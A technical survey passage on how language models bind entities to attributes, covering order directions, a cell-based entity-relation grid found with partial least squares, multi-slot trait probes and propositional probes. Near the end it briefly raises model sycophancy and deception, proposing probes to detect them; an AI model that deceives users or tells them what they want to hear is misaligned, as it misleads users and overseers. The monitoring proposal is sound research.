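All the prompts so far say which object goes with which box or person. Dai and colleagues also rewrote the boxes prompts to mention the same items without putting any object in a box. One version mentions an apple, places Box E "somewhere else" and describes the bell and Box F as "scattered around". The apple is still the first object and E the first box, but the prompt no longer puts the apple in Box E. If the direction encoded binding, an object and a box with the same number should no longer have matching coordinates.

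The rank correlation between the coordinates of objects and those of the corresponding boxes was still strong, only slightly lower than in the original prompts. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction primarily encodes order and little, if anything, about the relation.

Given this result, a probe that reads the same number from "apple" and "Box E" shows that each came first, but not that the apple is in the box. The result also supports the view that binding vectors record order. On this view, the model stores order whether or not anything is bound, and computes the binding by matching equal numbers when it has to answer a question. Dai and colleagues propose something close to this when they call the ordering information a prototype of the binding ID.

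However, the test only compares coordinates and doesn't edit them. A further test could ask what Box E contains after the rewritten text. The question would have no right answer, but moving the activation one step might still change the model's reply from "apple" to "bell". That would show that the model pairs items by order even when nothing in the text supports the pairing.

Matching equal position numbers also can't be the whole rule, because a box can hold several objects. If the first three objects are in the first box, the next two in the second and the last two in the third, the fourth object belongs to the second box. Dai and colleagues tried this arrangement and others with two, five and seven boxes. In each, objects tended to lie closer along the order direction to their own box than to other boxes. A cut-off on this distance also identified the right pairs better than a cut-off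 along any other principal direction. But objects that come early in these lists are always in boxes that come early, so order alone would produce some of this closeness. Dai and colleagues also took the objects' coordinates from queries such as "The coffee is in", which came after the full list, so the model could already have adjusted them to match the right box.

### Counting facts instead of names

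Lists with more names than facts give clearer evidence that the model takes account of what the text says. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou put double subjects like "Alice and Bob" into lists of four facts and compared the activation at the end of a question about Carol with the average activations for second and third facts in ordinary lists. Among questions about the first four names where the name's number differed from the fact's number, the activation was closer to the average for the fact's number in 99% of cases in Qwen and 96% in Gemma and Llama.

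The steering results were consistent with this. A vector chosen by the order of the facts produced the intended answer in 65%, 34% and 12% of cases in the three models, while one chosen by the order of the names never did.

Zhou also computed vectors from prompts that listed the names in the right order but left out the facts. These produced the intended answer in at most 4% of cases, compared with 71%, 42% and 10% for vectors of the same length from prompts with facts. This suggests that the activation records more than which name came first, since otherwise the vectors from prompts without facts should have worked as well as the originals.

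The experiments measured different things, which may be why these findings seem to conflict with the strong order signal in unrelated text. Dai and colleagues used rewritten prompts that still contain objects, and they studied the name in the query, about a quarter of the way through the model's layers. Zhou studied the last token of the prompt, about halfway through Llama and further on in the other two models. A model could first record the order of a name and later convert it into the number of a fact. Nobody has yet followed the signal from one token to the other in the same prompt, so this is only a possible explanation.

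Zhou describes the activation at the end of a question with a simple equation:

h = c + aₚ + ε

Here c depends on the text, aₚ depends only on the order number p of the fact in question, and ε is a remainder. The vectors a₁, a₂ and so on serve as addresses. The question determines which address the model uses, and the text determines what the model finds there. The differences among four addresses span at most three dimensions. In the three models, the subspace spanned by these differences accounted for 69%, 33% and 52% of the squared length of the changes between questions, compared with about 0.1% for a random three-dimensional subspace and 70%, 41% and 60% for the best possible one. The subspace is therefore low-rank, but the addresses do not lie on a single line, and in longer lists the later addresses are closer together.

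The addresses depend little on the relation. Vectors taken from lists of who eats what, with only their length adjusted, worked almost as well on lists of pets, cities, jobs, instruments and sports as vectors taken from those lists.

Training seems to produce this use of order in stages. Zhou examined versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during training. After 5 billion tokens, the difference between the activations for questions about two people had nearly the same direction whichever person came first in the list (cosine 0.98), as if the activation represented the person rather than their position. By 42 billion tokens, the cosine was −0.61, so the difference now followed the order of the list, although the model still answered only half of the questions correctly.

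### What the query activations leave open

Dai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they used only query activations. Their edits show that the order information at the second "Z" helps to select an object. They don't show how the model worked out the order while it read the list, how this information reached the query, or whether the objects in the list encode it in the same form. Feng and Steinhardt edited the names and countries in the list, so the two studies cover different stages of the process. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, later examined attributes in the context and added an index for the relation, because order alone gives each entity only one number.

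The 2024 study also does not establish which part of the model uses the direction. One candidate is the comparison of queries and keys in attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* isolates a component of this comparison in which a queried object matches the box with the same order number. Order also appears in the first few principal directions of the unprocessed queries and keys, which is consistent with the success of PCA on the residual stream.

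The task is also limited, since the edits start only from the first entity and every question asks for the object in a given box. Dai and colleagues note that all their prompts are synthetic and that they did not study how the choice of relation affects the subspace. In ordinary prose, entities recur, share attributes and appear in no fixed pattern, so it may not be clear which one counts as the second. Zhou's vectors still worked in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, but less often, in 45%, 42% and 14% of cases.

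### Objects in images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also use indices that record an object's location, independently of what the object is. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, had Qwen2-VL-7B complete captions for images of coloured shapes. At the last token, the location of the next shape to mention became distinct around layers 19 and 20, before its colour and form did. Exchanging the location part of two objects' attention keys was 93% to 99% effective in making the model name the other object's colour. The location signal was weaker when objects shared colours or shapes, which is also when such models more often confuse them. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied five models and traced the signal mainly to the vision encoder, the part that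 turns an image into tokens. The encoder also spreads the signal over the background. Exchanging only the tokens of two squares did not reliably change the answer, but exchanging the whole strips of image around them did. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's signal, the language part of the model formed a weaker one. Strengthening the encoder's signal corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's on questions about where objects are in photographs, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. The encoder's signal reflects both an object's absolute location and its position relative to other objects, while the language part's signal mostly reflects relative position, so it is closer to an ordering ID.

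## A grid of entity and relation indices

The order direction that Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found gives each entity a single number. If Ann has a job, a city and a pet, all three attributes belong to entity 1, so this number doesn't distinguish her pet from her job or city. A model might still answer a question about her pet correctly, because only one of the three words is an animal. It could also use the type of word to answer questions about the three-part facts that Feng and Steinhardt tested, since a country and a hobby are different kinds of thing. But if Ann was born in Oslo, lives in Lima and loves Cairo, all three attributes are cities, so the model must also keep track of how each one relates to her.

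In 2026 Dai and colleagues proposed that language models use a cell-based binding representation, in which the activation at an attribute encodes both an entity index and a relation index. Each pair of indices corresponds to a cell in a low-rank subspace. To answer a question, the model identifies the two indices and retrieves the attribute from the matching cell.

### Stories with two indices

The entity index numbers entities in the order the text introduces them, and the relation index does the same for relations. A relation keeps its index when it recurs with another entity. In one story, a table is manufactured in Australia, designed in Italy, exported to Germany and banned in Mexico, so these four relations get indices 1 to 4. The story then describes a brush designed in France and crafted in China. France is mentioned before China, but its cell is (2, 2) because design was the second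 relation in the story. China's cell is (2, 1) because crafting counts as the same relation as manufacturing.

Dai and colleagues created 1,000 such texts for each of five domains: countries, cities, jobs, objects and relationships between people. Each text has three entities, with four attributes per entity, and all twelve attributes are single tokens of the same kind. For each text, the researchers arranged the facts in a table, turned the table into template sentences and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite these as a short story. They then recorded the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at the attributes in the story.

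### Partial least squares

To find the subspace, they used partial least squares regression (PLS), which unlike PCA uses the labels, here the two indices, to choose its directions. If the rows of a matrix X are activations, centred on their mean, and y is one of the labels, the first direction w (a vector of length 1) is the one that achieves the following:

PCA: maximise var(Xw)

PLS: maximise cov(Xw, y)² = var(Xw) · corr(Xw, y)² · var(y)

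PLS can therefore choose a direction first even if activations vary only moderately along it, as long as it tracks the label closely. The method then removes what this direction accounts for from the activations, finds the next direction in what remains, and finally predicts the label from the coordinates along all the directions. With two labels, it finds directions that covary with a weighted combination of them.

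The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the mean label. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0. For a relation index that is equally often 1, 2, 3 and 4, an R² of 0.95 corresponds to a typical error of 0.25. An R² of 0.8 corresponds to a typical error of 0.5, which is already halfway to the next index.

scikit-learn's *Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression*, a page in the documentation of a software library, compares the methods on points with two coordinates. The label depends on the direction in which the points vary less. With one component, regression on PCA directions has an R² of −0.026, slightly worse than predicting the mean, and PLS has 0.658. With both components, PCA catches up at 0.673, since it no longer discards anything.

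PLS looks for directions that fit the labels, so it may find some that fit by chance, especially among thousands of dimensions. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) checked for this in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, where they applied PLS to facts that a model recalls from its weights. Seven components of Llama 2 13B's 5,120-dimensional activations predicted the birth years of well-known people with an R² of 0.91, but regressions on shuffled labels found no predictive subspace. Dai and colleagues also fitted their regressions to random indices as a baseline.

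### The grid

A few PLS components, out of 4,096 dimensions, predicted both indices almost perfectly in the stories. The results were consistent across the domains and the two models. Dai and colleagues varied the size of the subspace, using 15 components to compare datasets and 4 to study the meanings of relations. The fit was best in middle layers, such as layer 15, and worse at layers 5 and 25.

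The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the first two components. One direction separated them by entity, and the other by relation.

Suppose a story says "Ann was born in Oslo, lives in Lima and loves Cairo. Ben lives in Paris, loves Tokyo and was born in Delhi." The cities belong in these cells:

| | Relation 1 (born in) | Relation 2 (lives in) | Relation 3 (loves) |
|---|---|---|---|
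| Entity 1 (Ann) | Oslo | Lima | Cairo |
| Entity 2 (Ben) | Delhi | Paris | Tokyo |

A question about where Ben lives leads to cell (2, 2), so the answer is Paris. If the model uses the grid, raising the relation index by one should change the answer to Tokyo, and lowering it by one should change it to Delhi. Lowering the entity index instead should give Lima, where Ann lives. A single order number for each person would allow only the last change.

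The position of the grid depends on the subject matter. When Dai and colleagues used the directions from one domain to predict the indices in another, R² in Llama was typically between 0.45 and 0.8. Adding the average difference between the two domains to the activations improved the fit. They conclude that the grid's structure is consistent across domains.

However, their formula computes a separate average for each cell, so choosing the right vector requires already knowing the two indices that the regression should predict. For some pairs of domains, the added vector alone predicted the indices better than the unshifted activations did, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this vector may contain index information. Adding the same vector to every cell would avoid the problem.

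### Moving an answer from cell to cell

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked it questions by analogy. In one story, Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The prompt then ends with "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to", and the answer is Berlin. They used an analogy because it doesn't name the relation, whereas a direct question, such as one ending in "Jose is now living in", would repeat words from the story that the model could match to find the answer. In their account, the model takes the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", then looks up the cell at those indices.

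In the query, they changed the relation index at the example attribute, the entity index at the entity in question, and the indices at the last token. For the story about the table and the brush, the query pairs the table with Australia and asks about the brush, so the answer is China. Shifting the relation index at "Australia" from 1 to 2 should change the answer to France. Across the five domains and in both models, the edits lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer expected after the edit.

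The expected answer's logit can move closer to the original answer's without exceeding it, so these results are not success rates and can't be compared with Zhou's figures, which count complete answers. Dai and colleagues also chose the strength of the edit by searching between 0.4 and 1.6.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the activation of an attribute in the story instead of the query. For example, they moved the activation at "Berlin" to many points on the plane of the first two components and recorded the logit of "Berlin" at each point. They repeated this for the other attributes in 50 stories. An attribute's logit was highest within its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the centre. Some cells were missing from the resulting map, such as the one for entity 3 and relation 1 in one domain. Dai and colleagues say this is partly because two dimensions are too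 few to separate all twelve cells.

As a control, they compared two ways of disturbing an attribute's activation:

along the grid: h* = h + α Wᵀ(Wh)

along random directions: h* = h + α Rᵀ(Wh)

Here W projects the activation h onto the PLS components, R is a random matrix of the same size, and α sets the strength of the edit. As α increased, accuracy fell steeply with the first edit and changed little or not at all with the second. This shows that the model is sensitive to the PLS directions in particular, but the comparison is lenient because a random direction in a space this large usually has little to do with any task. Directions that carry other information about the attribute would make a stricter control.

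Dai and colleagues also looked for the attention heads involved. In the story about Sean and Jose, they swapped each man's birthplace with his home, so that Sean now lives in Phoenix and Jose in Austin. They kept the same query, but "Sean to Perm" now refers to a birthplace. The answer is still Berlin, where Jose was born in this version, so the two prompts have the same answer in different cells. Copying a head's output at the last token from one prompt to the other should have no effect if the head carries the word "Berlin", but should change the model's answer to Austin if it carries the cell.

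A fairly small set of heads, mostly in middle layers, had a large effect. Replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages reduced accuracy much more than doing the same to random heads.

### Meaning or order of mention

The relation index could reflect the order of attributes in the text, the order in which the story first introduced the relations, or what the relations mean. Dai and colleagues tested the first possibility by reordering the attributes of the second and third entities but not the first. In one reordered story, Eric "has a fondness for Dallas", lives in Boston and was born in Portland. Dallas comes first in his description but still has relation index 3. In another version, they left out two of his cities.

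The directions from the original stories predicted the indices in the altered ones with an R² of about 0.8, and vice versa. Shifting the indices still had the expected effect on the answer. The relation index is therefore more than a count of attributes since the last name.

This doesn't separate the order in which relations are introduced from their meaning. Each domain's template introduces its four relations in a fixed order, so the city with relation index 1 is the birthplace in every story. A direction that represents "birthplace" rather than "home" would predict the index just as well as one that represents "first relation". Starting some stories with the first person's home and others with the birthplace could distinguish the two.

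One of Dai and colleagues' own experiments suggests that a relation's meaning also affects its position in the subspace. They wrote stories in which some relations are near-synonyms. For example, Bob "works as" a coach and "serves as" an editor, but "hates being" a guard and "dislikes being" a student. The coach and the editor were close together in the subspace, and so were the guard and the student. If the subspace recorded only the order of introduction, the editor should be about as far from the coach as from the guard. Relations were also grouped by meaning when three of the four had similar meanings. A random projection showed no such clear pattern.

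They also tested whether the exact numbers matter by replacing the indices 1, 2, 3 and 4 with other increasing sequences, such as 1, 5, 30 and 100. PLS predicted these almost as well, so they concluded that the activations preserve the order of the cells but not exact numbers. But a regression with several components can fit any four values, even out-of-order ones such as 1, 3, 2 and 4, to four clusters that don't lie in one plane. Moving an activation along an index direction gives better evidence for an ordering, because one attribute's logit rises to a peak, then falls as its neighbour's rises.

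Zhou's results on questions suggest a larger role for order of mention. When the facts in a list changed places, a steering vector chosen by the new order redirected questions from one person to another in 69.7% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 9.0% for a vector chosen by the old order. But one index per fact was not always enough. For facts such as "Alice loves Bob", the activation at the end of the question depended on both the fact and whether the question asked for the person who loves or the person loved. Average activations for each combination of fact and role predicted the activations for new lists with an R² of 0.82 in Qwen, 0.65 in Gemma and 0.70 in Llama.

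Zhou also finds that changes of person and changes of relation do not add, and that the addresses of the individual facts predict how the two changes interact. In an exact grid they would add, so the step from Ann's birthplace to Ben's would be the same as the step from Ann's home to Ben's. PLS can recover both indices as long as some direction tracks each of them, so it would not reveal whether the changes add. The two studies' findings might differ because they mostly examine different tokens, although Dai and colleagues' edits also worked at the last token, where Zhou's addresses are. No experiment has compared the two accounts on the same prompts.

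### Less regular text

In the main stories, every entity has all four attributes. Dai and colleagues also wrote stories in 13 other patterns, in which most entities have only some of them. In one, Lee has a birthplace and a home, Rick has a city he likes and one he dislikes, and Ian has a birthplace and a city he dislikes. R² stayed at about 0.95. The directions also transferred well between most patterns, except to and from the simplest ones. Those have only four attributes, each with a different relation, so the relation index identifies the attribute and the entity index adds no information.

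The fit also stayed high when the stories switched between entities, for instance by giving the origins of a window, a glass and a keyboard before returning to the window's design. However, all these texts were machine-written from a table, with a clear set of entities and relations.

The researchers also tested text written by people, using Re-DocRED, a collection of documents with labelled relations. One document begins with a politician's date of birth, nationality, party and office, in that order, and these relations received indices 1 to 4. The researchers fitted the directions on one set of documents and tested them on another. They predicted the indices better for the 50 test documents most similar to the training documents than for the 50 least similar. Similar documents probably present similar facts in a similar order, so this result is again consistent with either an index based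 on meaning or one based on order. The researchers only read the indices in this test and did not edit them.

In ordinary text, it is also unclear what should have an index. If Ann hires Ben and Ben then moves to Lima, Ben is first an attribute of Ann and then an entity with an attribute of his own. Dai and colleagues leave open how a model assigns indices when a word changes roles like this, or when a text mentions many people and only some of them take part in the relations.

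## Information about two entities on one token

In the grid that Dai and colleagues describe, the activation at an attribute has one entity index and one relation index, so it links the attribute to a single entity. But attention can also bring information about other entities to a token. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the activation at the last full stop might contain Alice's trait as well as Bob's. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a model stores the traits of two entities on one token and, if so, whether it uses both to answer questions.

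A token that carries information about two people's traits must also encode which trait belongs to whom. If the model used one direction for "tall" and another for "cool", regardless of who had the trait, an activation containing both would not show which person is tall. The model could avoid this by using one direction for "the current entity is tall" and a different one for "the previous entity is tall". Bogdan and Lindsey call each way of representing traits, one for the current entity and one for the previous entity, a slot.

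### A probe that finds slots

They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters. Each character gets a name and four sentences that imply one of 15 traits, such as calm, honest or brave. George, for instance, watches raindrops run down windows and breathes in time with distant waves. Mark is bad at poker because his face gives him away. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activation in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of each sentence, which gave 32 activations per prompt. They chose full stops because traits seemed easier to read there than at random tokens.

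The multi-slot probe has K linear classifiers, one for each slot, and uses the same classifiers for every character. It also has eight routers, one for each character in order of appearance, which set the weight of each classifier. The probe predicts the trait of character e from an activation h in three steps.

1. The character's router gives each slot a weight, and the weights sum to one: αₑ = softmax(Rₑᵀh)
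2. Each slot's classifier gives every trait a score: zₖ = Wₖᵀh
3. The probe adds up the scores in proportion to the weights and turns the totals into probabilities: pₑ = softmax(Σₖ αₑₖ zₖ)

Suppose the probe has two slots and the activation comes from Mark's description, which follows George's. The first slot scores "honest" 5 and "calm" 0, and the second scores "honest" 0 and "calm" 4. If Mark's router weights the slots 0.9 and 0.1, the totals are 4.5 for "honest" and 0.4 for "calm". If George's router weights them 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 0.5 for "honest" and 3.6 for "calm". So the probe reads "honest" for Mark and "calm" for George from the same activation.

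Training determines what each slot is for by adjusting the classifiers and routers together so that the probe predicts the traits of all the characters described so far. A full stop in the first description therefore gives one training example and a full stop in the eighth gives eight, for a total of 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 examples per prompt. Bogdan and Lindsey kept a fifth of the prompts for testing.

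On these prompts, the probe was almost always right about the character the text was describing, and it was also accurate for the character just before. Accuracy was lower for characters further back, except for the first one, whose trait remained readable far into the prompt. The table gives the average accuracy over all characters and positions for three models.

| Number of slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B |
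|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

These averages look low because more than half of the 144 cases concern characters from two or more descriptions back. A probe that was always right about the current character and guessed the rest would score about 27%. If it was also always right about the previous character, it would score about 46%. The results for one and two slots are close to these figures. Bogdan and Lindsey used four slots in their main analysis because more slots added little.

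The routers' weights show what each slot does. One slot, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot, predicts the trait of the character being described. Another, the prior-entity slot, predicts the trait of the character described just before, such as George's trait during Mark's description. The remaining two slots represent characters from further back, with no clear division between them.

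To check whether the routing design itself produced this pattern, the researchers trained a separate ordinary probe for every combination of character and full stop. These probes showed much the same pattern, with high accuracy for the current and previous characters. Their overall accuracy was 50.3%, lower than that of the four-slot probe, which can pool examples from all the characters.

### Differences between the slots

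The classifier weights for the current-entity and prior-entity slots have a correlation of only 0.11, so the classifiers use largely different directions for the same traits in the two slots. One slot might still be a rotated copy of the other, in which case any two traits with similar weights in one slot would also have similar weights in the other.

Bogdan and Lindsey therefore computed the similarity between the weights of every pair of traits, separately for each slot, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A pure rotation would give a correlation of 1, but they found 0.34. They conclude that the model changes how it represents a trait when it copies the trait to the next entity's tokens. Noise in the trained weights would also lower both correlations. Training the probe twice and comparing the two versions of the same slot's weights would show by how much.

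### Questions about neighbouring entities

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the information the probe can read. They asked four kinds of question, each on 200 prompts that list six people with one-word traits, in the style of "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." In each test, they changed either a person's own tokens, which contain the current-entity information, or the next person's tokens, which contain the prior-entity information. They measured changes in logits, not how often the model's answer changed.

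One question was who came after Alice. The researchers swapped Alice and Carol in the original list to make a source list, then patched activations from the source list into the original.

| | Order of the list | Person before Bob | Person before David | Who came after Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Elaine | Alice | Carol | Bob |
| Source | Zed, Carol, Bob, Alice, David, Elaine | Carol | Alice | David |

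Bob's and David's sentences are the same in both lists, so patching the activations at those sentences preserves their names and traits and changes only the information their tokens contain about the rest of the list. If the model answers by finding a token that marks Alice as the previous person, the patch should change the answer from Bob to David. The logits did shift from Bob towards David.

Patching only the attention keys had a larger effect than patching only the values. This would be expected if the question's query matches a key that contains "the previous person is Alice" and the value then supplies Bob's name. Bogdan and Lindsey compare this mechanism to an induction head, an attention head that predicts "Smith" after "John" if "John Smith" appeared earlier in the text. Here the pattern involves whole entities instead of single tokens.

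The probe learned to read traits, but this question is about names. The patch also replaces whole activations in every layer, not just the directions the probe found. The result shows that the model uses the information about Alice in Bob's tokens, but it doesn't show that this information lies in exactly the slot the probe identified.

Another question was whether any two neighbours in the list have opposite traits. Patching wouldn't work well here. If the source list said "Alice is uncool. Bob is cool.", the activation at "cool" might already contain the conclusion that the two conflict, and the patch would transfer that conclusion. The researchers instead used steering, which adds a chosen vector to an activation. From 1,000 other lists, they calculated the average activation at a trait word when the person before had trait x:

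v(x) = average of hᵢ over cases where person i − 1 has trait x

In a list where tall Alice comes just before cool Bob, they then changed the activation at "cool" by

Δ = 0.1 × (v(uncool) − v(tall))

This should make Bob's token represent the previous person as uncool instead of tall, which conflicts with Bob's own trait. Adding Δ at the input of the feedforward layers made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made a report less likely. Adding Δ to the keys and values did not lead to reports of a conflict. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the feedforward layers at Bob's trait compare it with the previous person's, rather than attention fetching both traits at the end of the prompt for the model to compare there.

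They scaled the vectors down to a tenth because stronger steering seemed to destroy Bob's own trait, which the model then reported as unknown. Steering on Alice's own trait was less informative because it made a "yes" more likely in both directions, which suggests that it just disrupted the model.

### Questions about a single entity

The prior-entity information had almost no effect when the question concerned only one person. In one test, the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall. Alice was tall in the source list and funny in the target list, and nobody else in either list was tall. Patching Alice's tokens moved the answer towards "yes". Patching Bob's tokens, which should then have contained "the previous person is tall", changed almost nothing. One match anywhere would have been enough for a "yes", so the model does not seem to search the prior-entity slot for this question.

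The other test asked for the name of the tall person. In the target list Alice was tall and Carol was funny, and in the source list these traits were swapped. Patching Alice's and Carol's tokens changed the answer from Alice to Carol. Patching the tokens of Bob and David, who came just after them, had no effect. Bogdan and Lindsey also briefly mention further experiments in which steering with prior-entity directions did not change how the model recited the whole list.

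The same token can contain information that affects one answer and not another. A probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but the model answers direct questions about Alice from Alice's own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey warn against over-anthropomorphizing but compare this to blindsight, in which people respond to objects they report being unable to see.

An experiment with a different method suggests another role for later tokens. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that mention a name, such as a friend's, and then ask for it. They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name but let the final token attend to it. The model then often identified the right person in different words, such as "George" instead of "Orwell".

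In two of the five types of prompt, the model often gave a wrong name or no name at all. In these cases the final token paid much less attention to the name, and restoring that attention corrected almost all the failures. He and colleagues found that the other words generally did not store a copy of the name that the model could use, except for words that accurately and closely described the person, such as "a physicist" for Einstein. Later tokens can therefore help a model find a name without storing it.

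The prior-entity slot also creates a problem for methods that label features in a model's activations. Researchers often name a feature by reading the text around the points where it is most active. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a feature for "the previous entity is calm" would be most active in descriptions of people who may not be calm, so this approach could mislabel it.

### Two bindings on one token

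In all these lists, the model can find any person's trait on that person's own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey also looked for a text that would force the model to store two bindings in the same place: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

When the model reads "Alice prepares", it has not yet reached the object. The first token that can link Alice to the food is "food" itself, which must also link the food to Bob. To see why this is hard, suppose the model simply adds a vector for each name and each verb to the activation at the object:

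food: Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

drinks: Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

The two sums are equal, so they can't be used to tell who prepares the food and who prepares the drinks. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs would have the same problem if "food" and "drinks" each received both people's IDs but no information about the verbs.

Bogdan and Lindsey propose three ways a model could solve this problem. It could have a single vector for each combination, such as "prepared by Alice", and add two of these to the object. It could put "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another. Or it could avoid double binding by storing one pair at "food" and the other at the full stop.

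The test had 400 prompts, made from 100 versions of the text with four questions each. For each question, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "Alice is the one who prepares", and looked at the next word, so the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing. They left out replies where that word was neither of the two objects, so guessing would be right half the time.

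Bogdan and Lindsey compared these results with two easier ways of stating the same facts. In one, each fact has its own sentence, such as "Alice prepares food." In the other, the object comes first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." With this order, the model can store the food and its preparation at "Alice", and the food and its consumption at "Bob".

Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and they also did much better when the object came first. All three versions share the same facts and most of the same words, so the difficulty probably comes from binding two people at the object. However, the original sentences also have a less common grammatical structure, in which the object of the first verb is delayed. The object-first version has the same two-part structure but not this delay, so it does not fully rule out a problem with the grammar.

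A model could reach 75% accuracy without solving the task. If it stored only who consumes what, for example, it would answer both questions about consuming correctly and could guess on the two about preparing, getting one right on average.

Even perfect accuracy would leave some doubt about the mechanism. In the example, each person prepares one thing and consumes the other, so a model that stored only that Bob consumes the food could infer that he prepares the drinks.

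Qwen3-32B, the model in the slot experiments, scored barely above chance. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B are much larger but also made frequent errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Within each model family, the more capable model always did better. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the strongest models may have developed better ways of binding, but they could not examine the activations of these closed models.

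These results come from an April 2026 paper, and no one appears to have published results for newer models. The same test is no longer possible on some of them. Users cannot write the start of a reply or switch off reasoning on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). They also cannot switch off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

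A model that reasons before answering can restate the text as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Each binding then gets its own tokens, as in the easier version of the test, so a correct answer would be weak evidence that the model can store two bindings on one token. Reasoning could also help with entities from far back in a text, because mentioning them again would return them to the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

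### Slots in conversations

Bogdan and Lindsey also found the current-entity and prior-entity slots in conversations where the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. With five slots, the probe also found one for characters the current speaker had described in earlier turns. This slot switched between the user's and the assistant's characters as the speaker changed, and no slot was permanently assigned to either speaker.

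Traits the user described stayed readable slightly longer than traits the assistant described. The results did not change when the speakers described themselves instead of invented characters. The slots for older characters differed between model families, and the structure was no longer clear when one turn described several characters.

A similar arrangement exists for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. On the same tokens, the directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal. Each set stayed much the same when the speakers' roles were reversed, so neither was specific to the human or the assistant.

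Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotions with similar directions in one set also had similar directions in the other, unlike the traits in Qwen3-32B. The two studies used different models and methods for finding the directions, so this contrast may not reflect a difference between emotions and traits.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that such slots could support deception and sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Both could require a model to represent what is true alongside what the user believes. Researchers might be able to detect hidden sycophancy by finding the user's opinion represented on the assistant's tokens while the assistant appears to reason independently.

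This is a proposal for future work. The slot experiments used characters' traits and did not measure beliefs, sycophancy or deception. A probe alone would not be enough to detect sycophancy, because the user's opinion could be readable on the assistant's tokens without affecting the reply, just as Alice's trait is readable on Bob's tokens without affecting the model's output.

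## Reading bindings from activations when the model's answer is wrong

Information that is in a model's activations but not reflected in its answer could help people check that answer. If a text says that Greg is a nurse and the model calls him a physicist, the activations at "Greg" and "nurse" may still have matching binding vectors. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a method for reading such matches. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should produce the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist), regardless of the model's answer.

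### From tokens to propositions

Each text describes two people and gives each a country, an occupation and a favourite food, which makes six propositions. The main model is Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. It has 40 layers and 5,120 dimensions.

The method first uses separate probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods. To build the occupation probe, Feng and colleagues averaged the layer 20 activations at each occupation, such as "lawyer", and subtracted the average over all occupations, which gives one direction per occupation. For a new activation, the probe returns the occupation whose direction has the largest dot product with it, or none if every dot product is below a threshold.

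The method then assigns each country, occupation and food to the name whose activation is most similar to its own in a binding subspace. The type of word determines the predicate, so a country always takes LivesIn and an occupation always takes WorksAs.

The hard part is finding the subspace. The differences that Feng and Steinhardt estimated compare names with names and countries with countries, so they don't show how a name's binding vector relates to that of its country. Feng and colleagues hypothesised that a low-rank matrix H connects the two, so that

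b_E(j)ᵀ H b_A(k)

is large only when j = k, that is, when entity j and attribute k belong together. They also assumed that H ignores the part of the activation that represents the word itself.

### The Hessian method

To find H, Feng and colleagues measured how the model's answers respond to small changes in any direction in the model's activations. One could also fit H to pairs of activations labelled as bound or unbound, but it would then reflect only the binding vectors in the texts those pairs came from.

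They started with texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." To remove the binding, they moved the binding vectors of both names to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the countries. They then added a vector x to the first name and subtracted it from the second, and did likewise with a vector y for the countries:

Z_E0 ← Z_E0 + ½Δ_E + x

Z_E1 ← Z_E1 − ½Δ_E − x

Z_A0 ← Z_A0 + ½Δ_A + y

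Z_A1 ← Z_A1 − ½Δ_A − y

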